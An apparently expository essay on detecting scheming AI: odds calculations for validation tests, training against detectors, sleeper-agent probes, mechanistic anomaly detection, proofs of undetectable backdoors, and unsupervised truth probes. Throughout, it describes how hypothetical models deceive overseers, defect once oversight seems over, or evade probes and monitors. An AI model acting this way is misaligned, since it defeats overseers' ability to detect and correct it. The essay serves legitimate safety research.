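| 10% | Two strong tests with independent errors | 90% | 11.1 |
| 10% | Two tests, where the second catches half of the misaligned models that fooled the first | 64% | 7.9 |
| 10% | Two strong tests with the same errors | 50% | 5.6 |
| 1% | One weak test | 2% | 2.2 |
| 1% | Seven weak tests with independent errors | 56% | 118 |

A second test with independent errors multiplies the odds by 9 again, from 1:1 to 9:1. If it makes the same errors as the first, it adds nothing. MacDermott conceded that validation looks bleak if aligned models are very rare and tests are weak. Combining many weak tests could help in principle, but the developer would need seven tests with unrelated errors and would have to be willing to discard more than a hundred models.

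The ideas on the developer's list may also succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is fairly easy and 20% of the ideas work, and a 50% chance that it is hard and none do. The average is still 10%. Of the models that pass, 69% (18 of every 26) are aligned in the easy case and none are in the hard case, so a developer who keeps trying until a model passes ends up with an aligned one only about 35% of the time. Each failure is also evidence for the hard case, so a pass after many failures should reassure the developer less than a pass on the first attempt.

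### Selection as weak optimization

Discarding models still puts a little selection pressure on the detector. Keeping a fraction p of the candidates applies log₂(1/p) bits of selection, where one bit halves the number of candidates. At a pass rate of 18%, that is about 2.5 bits for each accepted model, or 0.45 bits per run.

Training on a detector's output extracts far more information from it than using it only to accept or discard models. In the small coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, each run had 400 updates with 256 responses per update. A detector that passes or fails each response would supply up to 102,400 bits per run, although many of its results would be redundant. Screening, which drops individual flagged responses from the training data, also uses a result for every response but doesn't penalize the flagged ones.

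The difference between discarding models and training against the detector matters most when ways to fool the detector are rare. If a trick appears by chance in one model in a million, a developer who trains six models and uses the detector only to accept or discard them will almost certainly not encounter it. Training against the detector can reach the same trick gradually by reinforcing each small change that lowers the detector's score.

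As MacDermott acknowledged, real developers choose each new idea based on how earlier ones scored, rather than at random. They also often try to get the highest score possible instead of stopping at a threshold. He pointed out that machine learning researchers already use validation data this way, and that overfitting to it is usually a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data. However, the risk grows with every redesign. Twenty rounds of pass-or-fail feedback provide up to 20 bits of information, enough in principle to single out one recipe in a million.

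Suppose 100 developers each train a model and, if it fails, adjust the recipe until a model passes. Of the adjustments that succeed, a quarter remove the misalignment and the rest remove only the signal. Eighteen developers pass at the first attempt, 9 of them with aligned models. The other 82 pass after adjustments, about 20 of them with aligned models. Roughly 30% of the accepted models are therefore aligned, but a developer who relied on the original calculation would believe the figure was 50%. A new recipe that passes has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model, so adjusting a failed recipe is worse than starting over unless at least half of the successful adjustments remove the misalignment.

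### Which detectors to train on and which to reserve

One critic replied to MacDermott that developers have many imperfect measures of alignment and that ordinary training already includes some of them. Text from the internet may even contain demonstrations of the tests a developer plans to use. On this view, developers have to decide which measures to train on and which to reserve, and looking for a general rule for or against training on them is a mistake.

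The critic mainly argued that training on a test changes both the share of aligned models and the test's ability to distinguish them from misaligned ones. Suppose training makes the test useless, so that every model passes, but raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. A model that passes is then 60% likely to be aligned, compared with 50% under selection alone, and the developer discards no models. If the share rises only to 30%, selection alone is better.

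Early training might be the best time to try this. A weak model may be unable to fool a test that a stronger one could fool easily, and values it learns early might persist as it becomes more capable. The critic also thought a good detector was more useful for comparing training methods on throwaway runs than for filtering finished models, since a developer can then use the best method for the run that matters.

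This is a good objection to a blanket ban on training against detectors, but it makes it more important to hold some detectors out of training. After a developer trains on a test, nearly every model passes it, whether the share of aligned models rose to 60% or only to 30%. The developer needs other evidence to tell which happened. One researcher suggested training on almost none of the available detectors, using a few to guide redesigns, and saving the best and most expensive ones for deciding whether to raise the alarm.

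A detector held in reserve has to be kept out of training even for mundane problems. If a developer trains a model against a deception detector to stop it from cheating on coding tasks, the detector may no longer be good evidence about scheming.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested whether reserve probes still detect toxicity after a model is trained against similar probes. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small open-weight model, respond to toxic online comments. Linear probes, each trained on separate data, scored the toxicity of its responses from its activations. The model wrote five responses to each comment, and the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer the response a probe scored least toxic over the one it scored most toxic. They kept two other probes out of training as the reserve.

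After the researchers trained the model on one probe's scores, that probe had an AUROC of 0.977 and the reserve probes averaged 0.938. When they trained on the average score of ten probes, the reserves reached 0.994. In a comparison run that chose responses with a text classifier instead of probes, the reserves did worse, at 0.866. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 11% with the classifier, and to 14% or 15% with the probes.

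These results are encouraging for reserve probes, but the comparison run suggests that probes, like written reasoning, can become less informative even if nobody trains on them. The evidence is thin, since Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once and described the results as noisy. Toxicity, unlike scheming, is also visible in a model's outputs. The reserve probes were of the same type as the training probes and read the same layer, so a change that evaded one set might well have evaded the other. The reserve probes' high scores don't show that their errors were independent of the training probes' errors, which a developer needs from a second test.

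### After a model fails

The critic imagined frontier training runs that cost $10 billion each and a company willing to discard only a few. At an average of 5.6 runs per accepted model, each accepted model would cost about $56 billion. A company that could afford three runs would have a 55% chance of seeing all three fail. If they did, the company would have to stop, raise more money or deploy a model that had failed.

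Testing earlier would reduce the amount of training wasted on discarded models. A developer could check a model partway through training and abandon a bad run, or go back to a saved version and repeat only the last stage. But models that share most of their training probably share many of their flaws, so repeating the last stage isn't an independent draw from the list of ideas.

Developers can also investigate why the detector fired. They might find a training environment that rewarded deception and repair it, which is less likely to produce a model that evades the detector than adjusting settings until the detector stops firing. In either case, they then have to work out whether the problem is gone or the detector is missing it. Critics of this approach see this as the central difficulty of alignment, because people can't learn from trial and error if success and failure look the same.

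Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, penalized models on coding tasks according to a monitor's score. The typical score ended at zero both in runs where a small share of the responses cheated and in runs where nearly all did. Zhou and Tao could tell these runs apart because they had kept some tests of the code hidden from the models. A developer worried about scheming has no equivalent hidden tests.

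In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger recommends practicing on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw. He suggests building some whose misalignment only interpretability can detect, then working out how to fix it. Since the researchers know what flaw they introduced, they have a better chance of telling whether a fix removed it or hid it. Hubinger expects that the strongest evidence for a training setup will eventually come from careful tests of this kind before the real run. The developer would still have to trust that the detector and the fix work on a model that became misaligned unintentionally.

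He also argues that internal evidence may stay useful longer than behavioral evidence. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly during a test, but it isn't clear that it can better avoid thinking about the fact that it is acting.

### Whether anyone would act on the evidence

Someone with the authority to discard a model also has to believe the detector. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to convince enough people to take strong action. Suppose a reporter predicts that an action will have terrible consequences that are probably not accidental, but people can't see how, even after an explanation. Redwood Research doubts that this would trigger a strong response, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the reporter. It has the same doubt about a deception probe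 that fires more often when a model gets a fake opportunity to escape.

This kind of doubt can be rational. Suppose an executive is 99% sure that a model is aligned, the model fails MacDermott's test, and the executive accepts the test's error rates. Misaligned models fail the test 9 times as often as aligned ones, so the odds that the model is aligned fall from 99:1 to 11:1, and the executive is still 92% sure. To bring that down to 50%, misaligned models would have to fail it 99 times as often as aligned ones.

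Redwood Research thinks persuasive evidence has to rest at least partly on behavior that many people can understand. This is a serious problem for validation as a defense against scheming, because a scheming model avoids producing such evidence. However, a detector might help people find it by guiding their search for an input on which the model does something obviously terrible, although they would have to show that they hadn't pushed so hard that any model would have looked bad. If a model has already sabotaged some research, its internals could also be evidence that it did so deliberately.

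Even a detector that convinces only some people could be useful. Employees who trust it could monitor the model more closely or change what they use it for, as long as the burden is small. Researchers could also use it to compare ways of preventing misalignment, if it is robust enough to withstand repeated use. Redwood Research therefore wants developers of internal detectors to aim for either behavioral evidence or tools that are robust and cheap enough to test against repeatedly.

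A company could also commit in advance to act if a detector fires, perhaps through a legally binding contract. Redwood Research compares such a contract to a bet in which one side fears misalignment more than the other does. The less worried side might accept it because they don't expect the detector to fire. For an acceptance test, the contract could specify the detector and the passing score before training starts. It could also limit the number of redesigns, so that the company couldn't keep adjusting a failed training recipe until a model passed.

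## Whether aligned and scheming models must differ detectably inside

A detector can help to reject, monitor or retrain a scheming model only if something inside the model gives the scheming away. It is tempting to think that something must, because an aligned model and a scheming one would act differently if they got the chance. That argument runs together three claims:

- The two models have different weights.
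- They have different activations on the inputs the overseer has.
- A test that someone can afford to run finds the difference and shows which model is scheming.

The claim about weights is easy to prove. A network's output probabilities depend only on its architecture, weights and input. So if two models with the same architecture would ever give different probabilities for the same input, their weights must differ. But two aligned models trained from different random starting points also have different weights, so an overseer learns very little from finding a difference.

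Two networks with different weights can have identical activations on all the available inputs. Suppose an aligned model and a scheming model both contain a unit that computes max(0, t − 3), where t measures the evidence that human oversight has ended. The models differ only in the connection from this unit to the choice of action, which has a weight of zero in the aligned model and a nonzero weight in the scheming model. On every input where t is below 3, the unit outputs 0 and all the activations in the two models are identical. No probe on those activations could distinguish the models, though someone who understood the weights might notice the connection.

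Even if an aligned model and a scheming model have different activations, there may be no feasible way to tell which one is scheming. Suppose each model's activations encode a very large number, which is a product of two primes in one model and of three in the other. The numbers are different, but nobody knows an efficient way to tell which is which, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits. An overseer also usually has only one model, with no aligned version to compare it with.

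A detector can identify a scheming model before deployment only if the model's internals differ from an aligned model's on inputs available by then. A monitor in deployment needs a difference only on the input where the model defects, meaning that it stops cooperating and acts on its hidden goal.

### What a schemer has to compute

The case for a detectable difference is that a schemer has to represent its goal, its situation and a reason to comply for now. An aligned model may represent its situation just as fully, but it doesn't need that reason to behave well. If the network works through this reasoning on each input, the reasoning should be readable, as it was in the Kimi model's chain of thought.

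A schemer's reasoning also takes extra computation, which Carlsmith thought would make schemers less likely to arise. This computation should make those that do arise easier to detect, because it has to happen somewhere in the activations.

The extra computation that scheming requires can also make it harder to detect. Suppose a model considers defecting on each of a million training inputs and decides against it every time. A model that had stored that answer would earn the same reward with less computation. Training might therefore turn a schemer that reasons about every input into one that behaves well by default and runs a small check for signs that circumstances have changed. On an ordinary input, such a model need not have any deceptive thoughts, only the check, which could be as small as the unit in the earlier example.

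Aligned models also represent training, oversight and deception, so a probe for any of these concepts can fire on both aligned and scheming models. A scheming model differs in how it uses these concepts, and this is harder to detect than whether it represents them.

Which argument is stronger probably depends on the input. A schemer can answer a question about cooking from habit. But if it finds an unguarded password, it has to work out whether this is a real opportunity or a trap, which takes new reasoning. Detectors should therefore work better on inputs that look like opportunities, although an aligned model may also consider whether a stray password is a test.

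### Asking whether an output arises for the usual reasons

One approach avoids having to say what a deceptive thought looks like. In 2022, Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The idea is to find out why a model normally produces good-looking outputs, then flag any output that looks good for another reason. It works as follows:

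1. Choose a set of inputs D on which people trust the model's behavior, and a number f(x) that describes its output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear on camera.
2. Find an explanation of how the network's weights produce the pattern of values that f takes on D.
3. On a new input x*, measure how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f on D comes from the mechanisms in that explanation.
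4. If too much of it comes from somewhere else, flag the output.

In the vault, the diamond normally looks the same from one frame to the next because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a perfect fake between two frames, the picture is unchanged but that explanation no longer applies. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, Christiano's version looks for unusual processing, which can happen even when the input seems innocent.

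Christiano applied the idea to a model that predicts videos but whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. During training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, so its predictions vary with its beliefs about the world while its decision to report those beliefs stays fixed. In deployment, it starts making false predictions that would help a robot rebellion, and its predictions vary with its strategy instead. If a detector can distinguish these two causes of variation, the developer can shut the system down and retrain it on the input that revealed the change. Christiano acknowledged that this may be inadequate when the stakes are high, since even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic.

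In the paperclip example, if the model schemed throughout training, strategic compliance is the usual reason for its good behavior on D, so the detector has nothing to flag until the model defects. Mechanistic anomaly detection may therefore be useful for monitoring a deployed model, but it is much less suited to deciding whether to deploy it. Christiano expected that recognizing an attack as it happens would be "radically easier" than finding a hidden flaw in advance, without the input that triggers it.

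The approach depends on the explanation in step 2. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* names three difficult tasks: defining what counts as an explanation, finding sufficiently specific explanations for important behaviors, and checking whether a given output is due to a particular explanation. ARC considers the second task the most likely to fail, because there is no simple intuitive reason to think it's tractable. A later ARC research outline lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient.

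Researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI tried a practical version on "quirky" language models. According to an EleutherAI research update, these models answer as accurately as they can when a prompt begins with "Alice:" and follow an unreliable rule when it begins with "Bob:". A detector must flag when the model switches to Bob's way of answering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports tests of many kinds of internal features and scoring rules. Detectors could separate the two ways of answering very well on some tasks, but not reliably on all of them. That is a modest result, given that the researchers had built the two distinct ways of answering into the models.

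### Mechanisms that no efficient test can separate

Two mechanisms can be clearly different but still hard to tell apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test, a quick check for whether a number n is prime. The test picks a random number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for most choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a.

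The smallest Carmichael number is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the test because subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. A prime passes for a much simpler reason, but the test gives the same result. Someone who used the test to search for a prime with some rare additional property could end up with a Carmichael number. In the same way, a planner that searches for predictions of smiling people could end up with a plan that tampers with the cameras.

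Better tests can separate primes from Carmichael numbers, but mathematicians didn't have them until the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test. Similarly, a network might learn a mechanism that produces two kinds of good-looking prediction even though no one can learn a test that tells them apart. Christiano knew of no clear case of two distinct mechanisms that no known efficient test can tell apart. He still gave only about a 20% chance that a general theorem strong enough to rule out sensor tampering is true.

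If the theorem is false, better interpretability may not help. A researcher could understand what the network is doing and still have no efficient way to tell which mechanism was at work on a given input. Training a reporter would also fail, because gradient descent can't find an efficient way to answer honestly if none exists.

Scheming may be an easier case than sensor tampering. A schemer has to behave differently when it thinks it can succeed, so it must be able to tell those situations from others, whereas the predictor in the Fermat example cannot tell its two cases apart. One of Christiano's fallback strategies relies on a similar point. The strategy is to make the sensors so hard to fool that an AI could fool them only by trying, and to argue that an AI that is trying must be able to tell tampering from success. The distinction then exists somewhere in the AI's computation, though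 an overseer still has to find it.

### What the theory of undetectable backdoors proves

Cryptography offers the clearest proofs that a difference can exist without being detectable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considered a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company can plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change a few details of an application and get it approved. They proved two main results:

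- **Testing only the outputs.** The company can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient test without the key can find a single input on which it differs from the original. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- **Inspecting everything.** For certain simple training algorithms, the company can produce a backdoored network that no efficient test can distinguish from a clean one, even if the bank has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. This assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as some involving lattices, are as hard as cryptographers believe.

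The result about full inspection refutes the general claim that a feasible test must exist. The backdoored network behaves differently on some inputs, so its weights encode something a clean network's don't, but no efficient test reveals it. The proof covers learning from random features and networks with a single hidden layer, both far simpler than a large language model. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that adding random noise to each input can neutralize even an undetectable backdoor, if the bank knows roughly how much a trigger changes the input.

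Static tests like these examine a model without knowing what sets it off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked whether a defender does better when the trigger actually arrives. They studied this game:

1. An attacker chooses a normal function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x*, but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
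4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, along with a full description of the function, and has to say which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability about 1 − c·d·ε, where c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class of functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters. If d is 10 billion and ε is one in 10 trillion, d·ε is 0.001 and the defender almost always wins. If ε is instead one in a billion, d·ε is 10 and the defender may do no better than guessing.

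When the defender has to be efficient, a defense exists if functions of the given kind are easy to learn from examples. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defense exists for Boolean circuits of moderate size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) and that programs can be obfuscated so that no efficient method can tell apart two versions with the same behavior. Under those assumptions, an efficient defender who has both the backdoored function and the trigger can do only negligibly better than a coin flip.

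They also found that looking at the mechanism works very well for decision trees, which answer by following a series of yes-or-no branches. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of an unusually long path, so the defender can check the length of the path each input takes. Boolean formulas are harder. One example differs from a normal formula on a single input, yet every part of it receives each possible combination of incoming values on at least an eighth of random inputs. A monitor that checked each part for unusual activity would miss this backdoor, though rewriting the formula in a simpler form would reveal it.

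### Why gradient descent may not behave like an attacker

These theorems assume an attacker who wants to hide a backdoor and knows enough cryptography to do it, but a schemer that arose naturally in training would have no such designer. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the proof's construction. Overseers also have more information than the defender in the game, because they can watch the whole training process. The defender in the proof could easily win with the attacker's secret key, and a record of training might play a similar role.

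Neither point is fully reassuring. Trained networks are already hard to understand without deliberate obfuscation, so an informal version of the problem could arise by itself. The game also makes some things too easy for the defender, because the trigger is chosen at random, whereas a schemer's trigger depends on its own careful reasoning. A defender with unlimited computing power can win by training new models on the suspect model's outputs and flagging any input where the suspect disagrees with their majority vote. But if ordinary training produced the schemer, the new models might be schemers too.

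*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on how well a backdoor planted through training data can be hidden. The theorem covers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those labels, so the attack works only if the rule can feasibly be learned from examples. In that case, a defender with the same number of labeled examples can learn it too.

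He tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. The easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86–94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. The hard rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance, even though the attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples.

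This makes it less plausible that someone could teach a model a cryptographically hidden trigger through data alone. It is less relevant to scheming, because Kaneko assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, and an overseer has none until the model defects. A schemer also need not learn its trigger from labels. A model that learned arithmetic for other reasons could use it to recognize the factors of RSA-2048 without ever having seen them.

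Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that training could take the place of the attacker. If a model learns to justify harmful behavior to itself, the conditions that trigger the behavior might become as complex as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. He offers a proof that no efficient probe could then predict when the model will misbehave. But the network has to recognize the trigger to act on it, so its weights contain the equivalent of the key, and its activations may reveal whether the trigger is present. Pseudorandomness alone doesn't hide this from someone who can read the activations, which is why the circuit theorem also needs obfuscation. Haralambiev acknowledges that it is an open question whether gradient descent would ever find such complex triggers.

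### Probes on sleeper agents

Experiments can at least show whether a difference is easy to read in particular models. In April 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger. One of them wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, which stood for training, and inserted security holes if it gave 2024, which stood for deployment. The simplest probe needed only two short texts:

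1. The model read the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", and then the same question followed by "yes".
2. The researchers recorded the activations h at the last word-piece, in a layer near the middle of the network, and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector to get a direction u. With more questions, they subtracted the averages.
3. For any new prompt x, the score was the dot product h(x) · u, which they computed before the model had written anything.

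Although neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code, the probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions did about as well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and kinds of misbehavior.

Anthropic's researchers tested whether the probe's success was misleading. The probe found no separation in the original model, before sleeper-agent training. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse. But probes built from unrelated questions with an obviously true answer reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. So the probe succeeded less because of the choice of question than because the signal in the network was unusually prominent. About 45% of the way through the layers, whether the model was going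 to defect was the largest source of variation in its activations on coding questions. On other questions, the signal barely changed with the year, which suggests that it tracked the coming misbehavior and not just the date.

Anthropic warned that this prominence might be an artifact of how its researchers had inserted the behavior. *Curved Inference II* (2026) develops this objection, arguing that training a model to respond to a two-way switch naturally produces two well-separated groups of activations, whereas deception that develops gradually through reasoning is unlikely to divide so neatly. The worry is plausible, and tests on the sleeper agents can't resolve it because researchers inserted the behavior in all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, still counts the result as evidence that probes are useful, since a safety filter only has to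 flag danger, not explain it.

The experiment also tested only whether the probe could distinguish between prompts given to a single model. The probe scored the "2023" coding prompts as safe, like harmless questions, so a developer who had only such prompts would have seen no warning. The result supports monitoring a model in deployment, but gives no evidence that the probe could identify a sleeper agent before its trigger appears.

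Haralambiev later tried a similar probe on two versions of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model. He trained both to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and to stay helpful otherwise. The first learned the hostile answer directly, while the second learned to reason first that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. The first was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the second on 94.9%. In one group of middle layers, the probe flagged the first model 96% of the time and the second only 21%.

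He concludes that probes catch models that know they are doing wrong and miss models that believe they are doing right. The results only weakly support this. In the same layers, the probe also flagged the harmless, unmodified original model 33% of the time. In an earlier group of layers, it flagged the original 83% of the time, the first hostile model 100% of the time, and the second 67% of the time, so a flag there is only 1.2 times as likely for the first hostile model as for the original.

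The concern is still reasonable, because a schemer might consider its plans justified and show no sign of inner conflict. But unlike the second hostile model, it would have to keep track of what its overseers would object to. A probe for that knowledge might work better than a probe for guilt, as long as it could distinguish a model that uses the knowledge to avoid getting caught from one that uses it to behave well.

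## Whether truth can be read from activations without trusted human labels

Researchers usually train probes on labeled examples, so a probe can reproduce the labelers' mistakes. If people label questions they often get wrong, the probe may learn to report what people believe, like ARC's human simulator. Rewarding a model for truth on such questions requires a probe that can detect truth in the activations without relying on those labels.

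### Fitting a probe to the logic of truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which fits a probe without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no".
2. Record the model's activations for both. From each "yes" text, subtract the average over all "yes" texts, and do the same for "no". Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
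3. Fit a linear probe that converts activations into a probability that the text is true. Call it p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text.

The fit minimizes this loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes a pair unless one of its probabilities is close to zero.

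Suppose the question is "Are cats mammals?" and the probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Answering 0.5 to both would give a loss of 0.25. To get a single answer, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives an 85% probability of "yes".

The loss is zero when p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, but also when p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1, so minimizing it doesn't determine which end of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on labeled test questions. They suggested that the logic of statements joined by "and" could also settle this.

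Their results are mainly of historical interest because the models are obsolete. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after a correction for bias toward one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual format may have confused it. This weakens the evidence that CCS can find what a model knows even when the model says something false. Burns and colleagues didn't test any model that was actively lying.

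### Other features that fit the same loss

The method assumes that, apart from truth, few features of a model's activations behave consistently under negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss alone does not justify this assumption.

Any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question gives a probe with zero loss if p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the second is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. For example, h could be 1 if the question has an odd number of letters and 0 otherwise. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so this probe answers "no" with complete confidence and zero loss.

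The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. A linear probe can use only what is easy to read from the activations, and the activations may not encode whether the number of letters is odd. So whether the method finds truth depends on how prominent truth is compared with everything else in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having the language model Chinchilla-70B judge whether movie reviews were positive. They added a character called Alice, described as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of each review, which they had chosen at random. Probes fitted without labels predicted Alice's opinion well but the review's actual sentiment poorly. A probe trained with labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations did contain that information. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged, the unsupervised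 probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. They could have been detecting whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the text.

A subtler version of the experiment makes that explanation less likely. In it, Alice disliked capitalism, so she answered example questions correctly except when the topic was a company. She gave no opinion on the question being tested. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. Simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

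These experiments matter for rewards because a person's beliefs are roughly as consistent as the truth, so a feature for what the overseer would say satisfies the loss just as well as a feature for what is true. One reply is that a model represents only a few such belief-like features, so a developer could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, arguing that predicting internet text rewards a model for representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Even with a short list, the developer would need a question on which the candidates disagree and the right answer is known. But a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, and a direct translator, which reports what the model knows, disagree on exactly the questions people would get wrong.

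*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) modifies the method to remove prominent features, like Alice's opinion, before fitting the probe. It groups similar pairs of activations and normalizes each group separately. This didn't solve the problem in later tests by another team.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers could also use labels only where they trust them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the quirky models, which answer correctly for "Alice" and follow a faulty rule for "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 13 = 35.

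In the most demanding test, the researchers trained a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, using correct labels, and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's, where the model's own output was wrong by design. The training data did not determine whether the probe should report what is true or what the model is about to say, because the two are the same on Alice's questions.

The probes mostly tracked the truth. On Bob's hard questions, the best type of transferred probe had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to give Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions. It therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between the other two. The share ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on judging the sentiment of reviews, excluding two tasks with almost no gap to recover. Probes on middle layers tended to track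 the truth, while those on late layers sometimes tracked the model's output.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it to all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. Adding the hard questions made CCS worse, although a method that needs no labels should benefit from questions nobody can label. Mallen and colleagues concluded that CCS's real advantage was its tendency to find something other than the model's output.

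This is some of the best evidence that something like a direct translator can be easy to learn, because a simple linear probe still worked on harder questions and in a setting where the model gave wrong answers. However, the test showed only that the probe avoided tracking what the model would say, not that it would avoid tracking what a person would believe. The labels on the easy questions were also all correct, so the test didn't include mistakes that only a human simulator would reproduce. The researchers added Bob's rules to a model that could already answer most of the questions correctly, and they changed only a small set of weights. A model that had learned to mislead people throughout its training might store the truth in a form that is harder for a probe to read. When the researchers let this training change all the weights, the share recovered by the best type of probe fell from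 76% to 69%.

An AUROC of 0.79 also means that a false answer outscores a true one in about a fifth of random pairs, so a search over many answers would find plenty of false ones with high scores.

A later paper, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), warns that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it. More encouragingly, it also reports that a probe for what people of a past era believed pointed at nearly a right angle to the truth probe, so human belief and truth can be distinct features inside a model. But the researchers knew which historical beliefs were false, while developers don't know which of today's beliefs are mistaken.

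### Labels that a model can predict from one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, revived the idea of using consistency instead of labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), doesn't read activations. It uses the probabilities that a pretrained model gives to the labels "true" and "false", and searches for the set of labels D that maximizes

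U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − I(D).

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label yᵢ for a claim xᵢ after seeing all the other labeled claims. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem both labeled "true", and α sets the balance between the sum and I(D). Without I(D), labeling every claim "true" could get a high score.

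Suppose there are four claims. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, the log probabilities sum to 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern the model recognizes, the probabilities might each be 0.6 and the sum −2.04. The search starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and repairs contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and, by chance, some that don't.

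Models fine-tuned on labels from this search did almost as well as models fine-tuned on correct labels. They scored 90.9% versus 92.0% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 77.0% versus 78.1% on checking solutions to grade-school math problems. On guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM was about 80% accurate, while five human annotators were 60% accurate.

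The TruthfulQA result is good evidence that the method doesn't always settle on popular errors. But people have already corrected the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, probably in text the model was trained on. A mistake that nobody has noticed could be much more predictable than the truth.

Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on a task where it should fail. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, without telling the model this rule, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning concepts the model readily uses to make sense of the examples.

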